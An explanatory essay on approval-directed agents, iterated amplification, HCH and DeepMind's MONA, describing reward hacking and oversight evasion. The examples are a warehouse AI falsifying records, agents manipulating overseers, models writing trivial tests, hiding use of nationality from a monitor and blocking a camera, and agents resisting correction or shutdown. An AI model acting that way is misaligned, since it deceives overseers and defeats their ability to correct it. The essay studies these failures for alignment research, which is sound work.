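# Approval-directed agents, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling: what was proposed, why its authors moved on, and what survives

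## What problem were these proposals meant to solve?

Approval-directed agents, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling are proposals for training AI systems to do work that the people responsible for them cannot fully check. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed the first in 2014 and developed the second over the next four years. Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the third in 2018. All three give the human judge more help from AI as the systems being judged become more capable.

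These proposals belong to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano uses the term narrowly, calling a system aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), a summary that includes his comments, gives the example of an AI system painting a wall. The system should aim to paint the wall whatever color the user wants. If it guesses the wrong color, it is incompetent but still aligned. Christiano admits that "trying" is shorthand and may not describe a neural network well.

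### Training by score

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in some setting and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it did. The training procedure then adjusts the program to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Today the program is usually a neural network, which contains many adjustable numbers, and the procedure shifts each one slightly in the direction that raises the score. Programmers don't have to write down how to play a game well, but someone has to supply the score, which is easy in a game with points.

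Most tasks have no built-in score, so whoever trains a system must turn "do this well" into a number, and the system may be able to raise that number without doing the task well. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues contrast two kinds of surprising behavior. A system may find an ingenious solution that no person had thought of, or it may exploit a bug in the simulator it trains in. Both can score well, so distinguishing them requires knowing what the user intended.

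Christiano described a worse case to Daniel Filan in 2021, on the podcast AXRP. An AI system runs the logistics of a warehouse. Records of how promptly goods arrived are sent to a data center and used months later as reward in a new round of training. A system that aims for good numbers in those records, rather than prompt delivery, has a reason to falsify them. Suppose it does, and the developers notice and add the episode to the training data with a bad score. The system might learn to leave the records alone, or it might learn to falsify them only when it can stop anyone from entering a bad score afterwards, since both behaviors fit the data.

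That story depends on developers at least being able to recognize a bad result, but the proposals start from cases where they cannot. Christiano treated these cases as a subproblem to attack first. He reasoned that if the reward captured what people care about well enough, and no single decision was catastrophic, developers could keep retraining the system and correct its errors as they appeared. A system that behaves well but does something irreversible in one decision out of a quadrillion needs a further remedy.

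### What a person can and cannot judge

How a person can supervise an AI system depends on how well she can do or judge the task. If she can do it herself, she can demonstrate it and the system can imitate her. If she cannot do it but recognizes good work, she can compare two attempts. Developers then train a model to predict her comparisons and use its predictions as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF requires only that she can pick the better of two attempts, but on some tasks she cannot. She may even want the AI system in order to find out which option is better.

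In his conversation with Filan, Christiano uses the examples of an email and an infrastructure bill. A person who asks an AI system to write to a friend can read two drafts and say which she prefers. If she is given two infrastructure bills, she has very little to go on, and a thousand readers might not do much better. Predicting which bills will turn out well is harder than writing them. Once somebody can make that prediction, more computing power will find a good bill, but nobody has an obvious way to predict better than humans can.

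Even an email can be hard for the user to judge, because a system that has sent a hundred billion of them may know far better than she does which draft will get a reply. She can partly make up for this by waiting to judge the email until her friend has answered, or by looking back after three years at how the system's choices affected the friendship. Hindsight makes judging easier, but it also gives the system more room to manipulate what she will see. The effects of a bill may take decades to become clear, which is too late for anyone who needs a training signal this year.

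Another approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, is to infer what people want from what they do. A system might study the many bills legislators have written, all of them imperfect, along with everything else people write, and work out what the legislators were trying to achieve. To do so, it must distinguish the mistakes in human behavior from the values, and in Christiano's view no data cleanly separate the two. The result would depend on the modelers' assumptions, and in 2021 he knew of no credible set of assumptions for tasks beyond human judgment.

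*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, described a milder form of the difficulty. It listed five practical research problems, including what to do when the true objective is too expensive to evaluate often. It called this problem scalable oversight, a name that now covers supervising AI on any work that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. More money can buy more hours of a competent judge's time, but for the infrastructure bill there may be no competent judge to hire. It is uncertain how soon this will matter. Christiano told Filan that AI might transform the world before it regularly did things people could not understand.

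### The picture of 2014

When Christiano first wrote about approval, most people who worried about advanced AI pictured a superintelligent system rather than a trained network. In 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, set out its research program. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) uses Bostrom's notion of a system "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and expects such a system to develop its own tools and strategies for exerting control, which it would then use to pursue whatever goal it had.

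*Approval directed agents*, a copy of Christiano's text on the now-defunct wiki Arbital, says that researchers at the time expected goal-directed machines to predominate and asked how to make the machines' goals agreeable to humans. A goal-directed agent takes the action it expects to bring about a set goal, so small errors in the goal can cause serious harm. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a later talk, illustrates this with Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron without making a dry floor part of its task, and ends up with a flood.

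Such an error would also tend to last. An agent that wants X will generally try to keep wanting X, because it would bring about less of X if its goal changed. If the agent is powerful enough to resist correction, its designers have only one chance to get its goal right. On this view, researchers had to specify the right goal exactly and in advance, for a machine whose workings nobody knew.

Christiano shared the worry but doubted parts of Bostrom's account. He talked with Bostrom while the book was in progress, and recalls finding no objectionable assumptions in the arguments but not sharing the expectations behind them. Bostrom took seriously the possibility that whoever developed advanced AI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dictate terms to everyone else. Christiano expected years of gradual and rather ordinary-looking progress, with many powerful actors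 competing.

### Prosaic AI alignment

In November 2016, Christiano argued that people might build "prosaic" AI by scaling up existing learning methods. He meant systems that match human abilities without any new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10 percent and thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. That estimate now looks cautious. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks, trained on huge amounts of data and then by reinforcement learning, and Christiano, looking back that year, found that his description fitted.

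Christiano gave the example of an automated company that uses reinforcement learning to maximize profit. While such companies are weak, their shareholders can collect the profits and the law can restrain them. Once the companies are much stronger than their owners and the police, neither is true any longer. Nobody knew how to use reinforcement learning to make a company do what its shareholders wanted rather than increase some easily computed number.

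Christiano thought alignment was worth working on before superhuman systems existed. In 2016 a researcher could already write a program and conjecture that it would reach superhuman skill with enough computing power. Nobody could yet write a program that they could even conjecture would be aligned, and Christiano saw little reason to think that learning the details of future systems would change that. Even if each possible design needed a different alignment method, he argued, researchers could bet on the most likely design. If that design had probability *p*, knowing the right design in advance would speed up their work by at most a factor of 1/*p*. With *p* at one quarter, not knowing the design would slow the work by at most a factor of four, which is not a good reason to wait.

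Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible and that safety first required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that claims of impossibility are hard to get right because they must cover every method anyone might think of. He added that if the pessimists were correct, the world needed to know early, since it would then have to rely on coordination between AI developers to avoid catastrophe. These are good reasons to do the research, though neither is a reason to expect it to succeed.

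With a trained system, human intentions enter largely through the training signal, so the question becomes who supplies the score and whether they can judge what they are scoring, rather than which goal to write down. Taylor et al. (2016), writing about the alignment of machine learning systems, consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system failing to discover some fact or come up with some strategy. By that demanding standard, relying on a human judge whom the system cannot yet fool is not a satisfactory long-term solution.

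### Competitiveness

Christiano wanted aligned AI systems to be competitive, meaning that they should perform about as well as unaligned alternatives while using about the same resources. He therefore rejected two ways of avoiding the whole difficulty, which were to keep AI systems to tasks that people can check and to leave the important decisions to people. *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017) defines the requirement by comparison with a "benchmark" AI, which is whatever system the available ingredients would produce if nobody cared about alignment. The task is to build an aligned counterpart that is nearly as efficient, using a method that keeps working as the ingredients improve. The problem is different for each kind of benchmark AI.

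People fail this test because they are too slow and too expensive. A program may make billions of small decisions a second, and a company that waits for a person to consider each one will lose to a company that doesn't. Reviewing only the large decisions is cheaper, but it brings back the infrastructure costs. An agreement to hold AI systems back doesn't remove the pressure either, because everyone who signs can gain by cheating, and if the systems are very powerful, a few cheats may overtake an honest majority. In his conversation with Filan, Christiano imagined a manager whose AI system produces outputs that are both valuable and dangerous for reasons the manager does not understand. The manager can decline to use them, but competitors who accept the danger will then run better companies and, over time, end up in control.

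The competitiveness requirement matters little if a single project gets far enough ahead to use slow, careful methods, or if governments can enforce restraint. Christiano says he treats competitiveness as much more central than Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, does. By 2021, Christiano had become less confident in restraint. The response to COVID-19 was around the 25th percentile of what he had expected, and it lowered his opinion of people's ability to do something new under pressure.

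If an aligned system falls short of the benchmark, the 2017 slides treat the remaining gap as a legal and political problem, which is easier to solve the closer the system comes. In a comment printed in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Christiano adds that aligned systems that cannot compete may still be good enough to help people in important ways. The requirement nevertheless determined the shape of the proposals. Human judgment was too slow to accompany every action, so people had to judge a sample of cases during training, and the trained system had to apply that judgment to the rest.

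### Proposals, people and institutions

Much of this work took place at the AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. Christiano proposes approval-directed agents. |
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues publish their list of five problems. Christiano is then at UC Berkeley. |
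| November 2016 | Christiano makes the case for work on prosaic AI alignment. |
| 2017 | Christiano finishes his doctorate and joins OpenAI, where he later runs the language model alignment team. With Leike, then at DeepMind, and others he publishes work on reinforcement learning from human comparisons. |
| May 2018 | Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, all at OpenAI, propose debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. |
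| October 2018 | Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei publish experiments on iterated amplification. |
| November 2018 | Leike and colleagues at DeepMind propose recursive reward modeling. |
| 2021 | Christiano leaves OpenAI and founds ARC. Leike moves from DeepMind to OpenAI. In December ARC publishes its report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. |
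| 2023 | OpenAI forms its Superalignment team, with Leike and Ilya Sutskever at its head. |
| 2024 | Christiano becomes head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Leike leaves OpenAI for Anthropic. |
| 2026 | Christiano returns to ARC as executive director. |

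## How would an agent guided by approval choose its actions?

Christiano explained his 2014 proposal with two characters, a human named Hugh and an AI system named Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called Hugh the overseer and Arthur an approval-directed agent.

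Let *R*(*a*) be the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give action *a* after reflection. Arthur does not know it for certain, so he chooses the action that maximizes its expected value given what he knows:

E[*R*(*a*)]

A goal-directed agent has a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. It chooses the action that maximizes the average utility of the outcomes that might follow, each weighted by its probability:

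E[*U*(outcome) | *a*]

The two rules differ in who works out the consequences. A goal-directed agent traces them with its own model of the world and takes whichever action leads to the best score, whether or not anyone else could see why. Arthur only has to predict how Hugh would judge the action, and leaves the reasoning about consequences to Hugh. In chess, a goal-directed program plays the move most likely to win, while Arthur plays the move Hugh would consider best after long thought.

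Christiano concluded that Arthur's decisions are only as good as Hugh's judgment or Arthur's ability to predict it, whichever is weaker. Hugh would give a brilliant move a low rating if he could not see its merit, and Arthur cannot find the move Hugh would like if he cannot work out what Hugh would conclude. If Arthur could predict Hugh perfectly, he would do what Hugh would have told him to do.

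Hugh could play the chess himself, but in the text that Arbital preserves, Christiano replied that the rule only requires a hypothetical rating from him. One Hugh can therefore oversee any number of agents while he does something else. The hypothetical Hugh can also think about a decision for longer than would ever be practical, with powerful computers, a staff of assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Instead of rating a chess program's final move, he could rate each choice of which possible continuation to examine next. If Arthur makes billions of such choices a second, each backed by Hugh's careful thought, the resulting system may be much smarter than Hugh. Christiano also suggested that one approval-directed agent could help to oversee its successor, an idea that grew into iterated amplification.

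About a year later he gave another reason to think that Hugh's task was manageable. Hugh needs to know only what the agent knows to score an action, whereas to score a whole possible future he would have to decide what a good future is, which may take more wisdom than humanity has. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* illustrates this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh can score the agent's choice without knowing where the diamond is, by working out which box is more likely to hold it given the agent's evidence and the time it has to think.

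### Rating a risky bridge

Hugh still needs a way to assign ratings. An obvious one, giving 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to all others, ignores how much better the best action is. Suppose Arthur can drive across a bridge or take a detour. He thinks the bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across, because under these ratings a fatal accident counts for no more than a wasted minute.

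One remedy is for Hugh's ratings to reflect the stakes. Suppose he rates a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0 and the detour 0.995. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, which is now lower than the detour's, so Arthur takes the detour. In general, if the chance of collapse is *p* and the detour's rating is *d*, Arthur crosses only when 1 − *p* is greater than *d*. A rating of 0.995 treats a collapse as 200 times as bad as a detour. At a 1 percent risk of collapse, Arthur takes the detour if Hugh's ratings treat a collapse as more than 100 times as bad.

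Hugh can also rate the decision by what Arthur knew when he made it, and mark down any crossing where Arthur hadn't established that the bridge was safe. Christiano recommended doing both. But to rate this way Hugh has to understand what Arthur was thinking, and Christiano only sketched how Hugh could do that. Hugh could be given enough time and help to study Arthur's thoughts, or he could approve only of internal changes that keep those thoughts comprehensible. Christiano also said that Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh even when Arthur already has the right answer, so that Arthur also asks when he wrongly believes he has it.

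With ratings like these, Arthur's rule comes close to maximizing expected utility, using Hugh's utilities. The two designs lead to different choices when Hugh would misjudge an action's consequences, and both the safety and the weakness of the proposal come from those cases.

### What the design was supposed to avoid

A goal-directed agent with a mistaken goal has a reason to protect that goal from correction. Arthur has no fixed theory of rational choice or list of values, and in a situation nobody foresaw he does whatever Hugh would approve of there. Christiano thought this would make him easy to correct. An agent that wants to learn its user's preferences might calculate that it would learn the most by taking her brain apart, and an agent ordered to shut down might calculate that it would serve her better by staying on. An approval-directed agent would avoid both actions as long as it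 predicted that she would object.

This flexibility is also a risk, since Arthur will replace his overseer if Hugh would approve of the replacement. If Hugh is wrong about the new overseer, nothing else in the design corrects the error. Christiano accepted that overseers would change and expected their values to stay stable, especially if the changes came gradually.

He also claimed that the design fails gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur does careless work, and somebody soon notices. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a motive to hide the problem. But this example favors his claim, because apathy produces errors in no particular direction. If Hugh has a consistent blind spot, he will rate one kind of bad action highly, and an agent that looks for the highest-rated action will tend to find it.

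Specifying the wrong overseer would be worse. If Arthur's ratings came from some other intelligent being, that being would approve of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, to keep him from fixing the mistake. Christiano thought a failed attempt to specify Hugh was unlikely to specify another mind by accident. He worried more about versions in which Arthur learns from examples of ratings, because an intruder could enter false ones, and Arthur might act on them as soon as he expected them.

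Arthur gains nothing from making Hugh more generous later, because he chooses each action for the rating that action would get. Christiano contrasted him with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes its total future reward and so has reason to seize control of whatever produces it. Arthur can still gain from an action whose description misleads Hugh. In the later text, Christiano conceded that once real people review actions, training will favor actions that distort the reviewers' judgment. This incentive operates only when a person views the action, not when the system carries it out, but some safety researchers still considered it fatal.

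### Goals inside the agent

Christiano ended the 2014 post with three concerns. He was cautiously optimistic about two of them, whether approval-directed agents could be useful without an extremely powerful overseer and whether examples could define approval. He thought the most important concern was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behavior inside it.

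To predict accurately what Hugh would say after hours of thought, Arthur may have to decide which calculations to run and what information to gather. If he makes those decisions because they improve his predictions, part of him is pursuing a goal. Christiano proposed applying the approval rule to these decisions too, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it. This might also protect against Hugh's mistakes. An agent that searches for highly rated actions will find some that Hugh overrates. Hugh would disapprove of a search for his own errors, so an agent whose internal decisions were also guided by approval would not run that search.

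The extension cannot cover every operation, because checking whether Hugh would approve of moving a number from one part of memory to another itself requires moving numbers around. At some level the program has to run without this check, and Christiano pointed out that the same is true of goal-directed agents.

*Abstract approval-direction* describes two ways to organize the inside of such a system. Its designers could choose every internal step to raise the approval of the final action, or define a separate approval function for each internal decision. Christiano preferred the second. However, ordinary neural network training works backward from the final score, which is only a crude guide to which internal steps a person would endorse, so a system meant to work the second way may end up working the first way. He thought even that was tolerable, because a flawed internal notion of a goal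 would have to cause irreversible trouble within a single action to do serious harm.

That reply addresses an agent that reasons badly about goals. It is a weaker answer to the problem of an agent that comes out of training with a goal of its own. Christiano had raised this possibility in 2014, when he discussed searching through many candidate agents and keeping those that behaved well. He wrote that agents that earn approval in tests may not seek it elsewhere, just as humans don't reliably maximize their reproductive success. At the time he doubted that such a search could produce approval-directed agents or that anyone would build advanced AI that way. He later withdrew the first doubt and prioritized systems trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network.

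### A version that could run

In 2015 and 2016 Christiano restated the proposal as a reinforcement learning scheme, and said that somebody could write the code for it immediately. Each time the system has to act, a learning algorithm proposes an action. Most of the time the system carries it out. With a small probability it instead sends a description of the action to a human operator, who scores it between −1 and 1 with the help of automated assistants that work on the same principle. Training pushes the learner toward actions that would score well if the operator reviewed them. Because actions are picked for review at random after the learner proposes them, a few scores can govern all of its behavior.

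He set a demanding test for success. An approval-directed agent should be able to do any task that developers can already automate, using not many more resources, and in a way the operator would be happy with. This is difficult because the agent must make its actions understandable to the operator. Developers can train a drone to fly by rewarding good flights, but training one to explain why a particular motor adjustment was right is much harder.

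The other problem was that the learner could manipulate the operator. Christiano used a second learner that could rebut the first, which might expose an attempt to deceive her. This would not help if the first learner's output threatened her, or compromised her computer so that it registered approval before she consulted anyone. He had earlier suggested passing outputs through a slightly less intelligent filter, but dropped the idea because the stronger algorithms might implicitly communicate with the filter, and its limitations would then not guarantee anything.

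### MONA

The closest modern test of these ideas came from Google DeepMind in January 2025. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused on multi-step hacks, where an early action sets up a later payoff, such as falsifying warehouse records and then blocking the correction. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In a companion post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say they drew the approval part from Christiano's approval-directed agents.

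Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to maximize the reward it earns now plus the rewards expected later:

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA cuts off everything after the first term and adds an approval score, *A*₀:

*r*₀ + *A*₀

The approval score is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves later prospects, made without seeing what follows. When the immediate reward is zero, this is essentially Arthur's rule with real ratings instead of hypothetical ones. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, but not later ones. So it can still gain by making a single step look better than it is, as Christiano had conceded.

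In their first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, and the code earned reward according to how many of those tests it passed. The researchers gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards. The only difference was that MONA did not use the reward for the code to train the test-writing step.

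After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. It earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. The setting was somewhat artificial, since the researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

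Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too, since a trivial test is still correct. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the scoring model, though told to check correctness, also gave more thorough tests higher scores. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. He defended the setup as a fair imitation of a person who cannot identify the trick but finds ten identical tests odd. That seems reasonable, but it means that MONA only removes the incentive to hack. Either the overseer's mild preference or the model's existing habits still has to favor the honest step.

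In the second experiment, a model summarized invented loan applications and then accepted or rejected each applicant from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent avoided the monitor's penalty and still scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed the nationality on otherwise identical applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as it could have using the finances alone, and changing the nationality hardly affected its performance.

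The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from DeepMind's released data. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time and did the intended task 7.7 percent of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task 99.9 percent of the time. MONA also stopped the cheating in an agent that started with a policy of always cheating, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the hack. However, the approval in these runs was ideal, because the researchers computed it from a policy that already did the task perfectly.

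### When the overseer looks ahead

The benefit depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model read the summary and make the decision, then used the quality of that decision as the approval score instead of judging the summary directly. The agent learned to write summaries that steered the frozen copy, and the hacking returned.

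This result matters for the 2014 proposal because Christiano wanted to give Hugh hindsight, among other resources. If hindsight means seeing what an action led to, Hugh can end up rewarding a trick because it worked, without recognizing it as a trick. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that the overseer predict how useful a step will be without seeing what the agent does next. Asking whether the step would help her finish the task herself is safer still, but it rules out more good strategies. An overseer who instead waits for the real outcome and rates the step by it has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

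An overseer who predicts where an action will lead may still approve the first step of a bad plan. Filan raised this objection, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo had made in 2020. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and the overseer reads the first paragraph and predicts that the finished book will sell well. She approves, without noticing that the book will be propaganda for AI. Lindner agreed that such a plan could be optimal even under MONA, but he doubted that training would find it, because training changes a model gradually and the early steps of a hack usually look strange.

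Filan answered that small steps could lead there too if each one improved the imagined result. He and Lindner agreed that the method fails when the overseer foresees the good result but not the trick behind it. An overseer who foresees neither gives the trick no special credit, and one who foresees both will disapprove. Lindner thought a person who thinks a plan through was unlikely to foresee only the result, but he accepted that it could happen if she relied on a prediction market, where some traders might foresee the high reward without caring how the agent would get it.

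MONA also does not resolve Christiano's main worry, because it changes what training rewards, and an agent may have goals that differ from its reward. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that an agent could reason about its own situation and take a single step that commits its later selves to its present goals. This remains possible even though nothing in the training encourages it.

### The price in performance

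DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its 37th move in the second game at first looked like a blunder to top players. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because a human overseer would not have seen its value in advance. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example was less clear, because Lee took the move seriously when he saw it and looking ten moves ahead is often enough to make sense of a surprising opening. Filan suggested training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur and measuring how much better than the amateur it became. Lindner liked the experiment but did not commit to running it.

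Suppose the approval score for a step is the total reward an expert could expect if she took over afterwards. In theory, an agent that perfectly maximizes immediate reward plus this score will do at least as well as the expert, because her own choice is always among its options and it departs from that choice only when another step scores higher. The limit in Christiano's rule about the weaker of the two is therefore Hugh's ability to judge the next step, which may be well above his ability to do the task. Lindner gave the example of research proposals, where he often recognizes an excellent idea that he would not have had himself.

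It is still unclear how much performance an agent loses when its overseer is realistic rather than ideal. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with a model trained to tell intended behavior from cheating. In his best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in DeepMind's experiments, so the low rate may be due to too little training as much as to a poor overseer. An agent that rarely completes the task also has few chances to show whether it would cheat.

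Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised better monitoring first, because they judged that developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and do not trust the monitor to catch them all. Ordinary reinforcement learning against such a monitor may teach the agent to evade it, as the loan experiment showed.

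## How does iterated amplification train a system beyond its supervisor?

In February 2016 Christiano proposed ALBA, a procedure based on his idea that one approval-directed agent could help oversee the next. A person trains the first learner by rating what it does. Copies of that learner then work as a group to oversee the training of a second learner. The group is slower than a single copy but more capable. Copies of the second learner oversee a third, and so on.

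ALBA alternates two steps. Amplification combines many copies of the current AI system into a slow but more capable overseer. Distillation trains a fast system to reproduce that overseer's judgments, or to earn its approval. Christiano wrote the procedure as a program, *alba*, to specify exactly how the parts would fit together, and ran it with stand-ins for AI systems that did not exist. In his notes on the code, he conceded that the scheme had "a number of deal-breaking problems". The alternation was kept despite these problems, and by 2018 it was called iterated amplification, or IDA, for iterated distillation and amplification.

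### The recursion

The researcher Stuart Armstrong, who doubted that the procedure was safe, condensed it into one line in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018):

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is the human overseer, and A[n] is the AI system after *n* rounds of training, starting from A[0]. Amplify(H, A[n]) is a team of H and as many copies of A[n] as she wants to consult. Distill is a training step that turns this slow team into a single fast system, A[n+1], which becomes H's assistant in the next round. H takes part in every round, though her share of the work shrinks as the assistants improve.

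OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of securing a computer network, which is too large for one person to watch. A person can look at one line of a log file and say whether it is suspicious, so training begins with tasks of that size. Later, H has to defend a whole collection of servers and routers. She asks one copy of the current system about attacks on the servers, another about attacks on the routers, and a third about how the two kinds of attack might interact. She reads their answers and decides what to do. After training on many such decisions, the next system can answer the question about the whole network directly, and H can use it as an assistant on something larger.

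In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, a system starts at ability *X*, and amplification raises that to *X* + *a*. Distillation then makes the system faster but loses some ability, leaving *X* + *a* − *d*. The system improves only while *a* is greater than *d*. Christiano commented on the summary that he expected the rounds to run continuously inside a single training process, not as the series of separate training projects that the notation suggests. He expected this process to take exactly as long as ordinary training.

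The simplest way to distill is imitation, in which the new system learns to predict what the team would answer. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, called this version imitative amplification in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He paired it with a safeguard in which the team also inspects the system it is training each time the training target changes.

Christiano preferred to train the new system to take whatever action the team would approve of most. This is the approval-directed agent again, but its dependence on Hugh's judgment matters less here. The new system doesn't need to be more capable than its overseer, because the overseer is now Hugh working with AI assistants, with better assistants each round. Christiano therefore thought that maximizing approval might be acceptable as part of iterated amplification, even if it would be too limiting by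 itself.

### Humans consulting HCH

If every step worked perfectly, the recursion would approach an ideal that Christiano had described in January 2016. In that ideal, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on. Christiano named this process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that Yudkowsky came up with.

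A version with definite limits is easier to picture. Suppose each person may ask ten subquestions, and the tree of people extends five levels below the first. The top level has one person, the next has ten, and the one below that has a hundred. The total is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111

people. If each of them worked for a quarter of an hour, answering one question would take almost 28,000 hours of labor, or about fourteen years for someone working full time.

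The recursion is a way to get that answer without employing those people. Suppose the first AI system imitates Hugh perfectly when he works alone, and Hugh consults ten copies of it. Together they do the work of eleven people, and a second system trained to imitate them perfectly can do that work by itself. In the next round Hugh consults ten copies of the second system, and the team does the work of 111 people. After five rounds he has a single system equivalent to 111,111 people, although he never consulted more than ten assistants at a time. Real training would lose something in each round, so real systems would fall short of this.

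HCH also specified a process for Hugh's long reflection, which the 2014 proposal had left undefined. In 2016 Christiano knew of no better way to define a person's considered judgment precisely, though he granted that HCH had plenty of problems. A system built to approximate HCH can be no more capable than the learning algorithm it uses, and he did not know whether it would even match that algorithm. He also saw a conflict between capability and safety. If Hugh distrusts much of what his assistants tell him, he will get less done, but the result is more likely to reflect what he wants.

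A reader of Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (republished in 2018) pointed out that more than one process may satisfy the definition of HCH, because HCH is defined in terms of itself. For example, if Hugh repeats whatever answer the machine gives him, then any answer it gives matches his. A tree with a fixed number of levels avoids this problem because the people at the bottom have nobody to consult and must answer on their own.

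The number of people in HCH shows how much labor it could bring to a question, but not how good the answer would be. A hundred thousand people who each see one fragment of a problem may or may not do as well as one person who spends fourteen years on all of it, depending on whether hard problems can be broken into small pieces. Researchers later tried to test this with human volunteers.

### The inductive argument for safety

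Iterated amplification would be of little use if its systems became less trustworthy as they became more capable. Christiano argues that this need not happen, and his argument has the form of a mathematical induction, which proves that every member of a series has a property by showing that the first member has it and that whenever one member has it, the next does too.

The starting point is a system that H trains herself, on tasks she can do or judge without help. If that system is aligned, then every later system will be aligned too, provided that two premises hold in each round:

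- Amplification preserves alignment. If A[n] is aligned, the team of H and many copies of A[n] is aligned as well.
- Distillation preserves alignment. If the team is aligned, the system that learns from it is aligned as well.

The argument for trusting the team is that H runs it. She gives each assistant a limited job, of the sort an honest human assistant might do, and decides what to make of the results. The new system is supposed to be trustworthy because the team oversees it. The team is more capable than the new system because it consists of a person and several copies of a system that is nearly the new one's equal. If this remains true to the end, nobody ever has to supervise something smarter than themselves and their assistants combined.

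The induction works only if both premises hold at every step, and critics attacked both. Armstrong argued that "preserve alignment" was not well defined, because a system is aligned only with respect to certain tasks and certain powers. A spam filter does what its owner wants as long as it can only filter. The recursion gives A[n+1] harder tasks and more options than A[n] had, so A[n+1] could behave well on the old tasks and still behave badly on the new ones. The main dispute about the proposal became whether the induction survives such objections.

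H and her assistants must also outperform a single assistant in every round, up to whatever level of skill people eventually want. Otherwise the systems will stay aligned but stop improving. Christiano wavered about how hard this would be. In *Capability amplification*, an older essay that he republished in 2019, he called it less tractable than the other research problems he had set out. In October 2017, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he wrote that designing an amplification step that preserves alignment was a tractable problem that researchers could already study. The same year he gave a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train benign agents as good as the best reinforcement learners of their kind.

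Some of his readers expected a much larger slowdown. One compared how long OpenAI would need to build a general AI system if it ignored safety with how long it would need to build an aligned one if every distillation step had to be supervised learning that people could trust. This reader gave a 30 percent chance that the aligned system would take at most ten times as long, and a 60 percent chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. The reader reasoned that a search over all possible networks will usually find something better than a search restricted to safe ones. That is a sensible starting assumption, but the reader knew of no strong evidence either way and based neither estimate on an experiment.

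### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

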